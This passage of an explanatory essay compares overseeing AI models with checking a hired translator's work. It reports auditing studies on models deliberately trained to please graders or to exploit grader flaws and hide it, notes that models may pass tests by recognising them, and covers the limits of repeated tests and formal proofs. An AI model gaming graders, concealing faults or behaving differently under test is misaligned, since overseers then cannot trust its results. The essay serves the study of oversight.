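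The manufacturer does much the same when it replaces a test piece with a small paid job, but it cannot find out whether the vendor recognized the job as a test.

### Models with planted faults

Before relying on these methods, researchers tested them on models they had deliberately given faults. Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please its grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, their method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

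Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had read an invented research paper about 52 flaws in automatic graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and was then trained to exploit 47 of them and keep quiet about it. An AI agent questioned the model and examined its internal activity to find out why it behaved oddly. Agents with access to the worded descriptions could find the reason even without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. However, they did not find significantly more of the odd behaviors.

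The agents had two kinds of help that an overseer looking for an unknown fault would not have. They knew from their instructions that the model had a fault, which is like telling a reviewer that there are errors on the page. The researchers also knew from earlier work which part of the network to read, and descriptions taken from a later part did not mention the graders' flaws as such.

### What the manufacturer has and the AI developer lacks

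A person who reads both languages can settle a dispute about the Finnish manual, though that person may be expensive or biased. Christiano pointed out that nearly all the knowledge in language models in 2020 came from some human, but he expected later systems to discover things that nobody knows. An overseer could not check those discoveries by hiring a better-qualified reviewer.

Practical tests don't need a reviewer who can judge the work. If an AI system designs a hay rake, the manufacturer can build one and see whether it rakes hay, even if no engineer understands the design. This works when results come quickly and a failure does little damage. It is much less useful for a plan that takes ten years to succeed or fail, or for a system that might do something irreversible.

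### Advantages a vendor would never allow

In other ways an AI model is far easier to check than a translator. The manufacturer couldn't repeat Højmark's experiment with its Finnish translator, because it would have to make two copies of the translator, convince one that it rewards speed and the other that it rewards accuracy, and then compare their manuals. It also can't look inside the translator's head, which overseers can do with a model, though imperfectly.

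An overseer can also easily repeat a test on a model hundreds of times, whereas a translator who received the same page that often would refuse or at least ask questions. The researchers collected roughly 300 attempts for each condition in the test with the promise. If a model attempts a task 300 times without failing, the rule of three puts its true failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to situations like the test, though, and a model may pass all 300 times because it recognizes the test. Repetition also won't help if the overseer can't recognize a failure.

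Because these checks are easy to run, developers may be tempted to use them in training too, and the model may then learn to pass a check without correcting the fault. Keeping at least some checks out of training would be prudent.

### Proofs that a machine can check

For mathematics and some software, an overseer can check an AI's work with almost no need to trust the AI. A *proof assistant* such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules. If every step follows, the proof is correct, even if a dishonest AI wrote it and nobody can follow the argument. Translation buyers have no such tool, because there are no fixed rules for deciding whether a Finnish sentence means the same as an English one.

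A checked proof shows only that the formal statement is true, so someone still has to confirm that the statement matches what people meant. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists of numbers correctly, and the formal requirement is that each number in the output be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a useless program could have a valid proof. The company should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

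A manager who knows what sorting is but can't read the formal language is like the buyer of a Finnish manual. The formal statement is in effect a translation of what the manager asked for, and the manager has to trust whoever wrote it. But only the statement needs a human reader, and it is usually much shorter than the proof. A two-line statement may have a proof of several thousand lines.

Some checks on translations also work for formal statements. A second specialist who has not seen the original request can translate the statement back into plain English. "Each number is at least as large as the one before it" would be translated back accurately, but the manager might not notice that it doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Planted errors are more likely to expose the omission. The manager can list wrong outputs for the input [3, 1, 2], such as [3, 2, 1],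 [1, 2] and an empty list, and have the specialist test whether the requirement rejects them, which would show that it rejects only the first.
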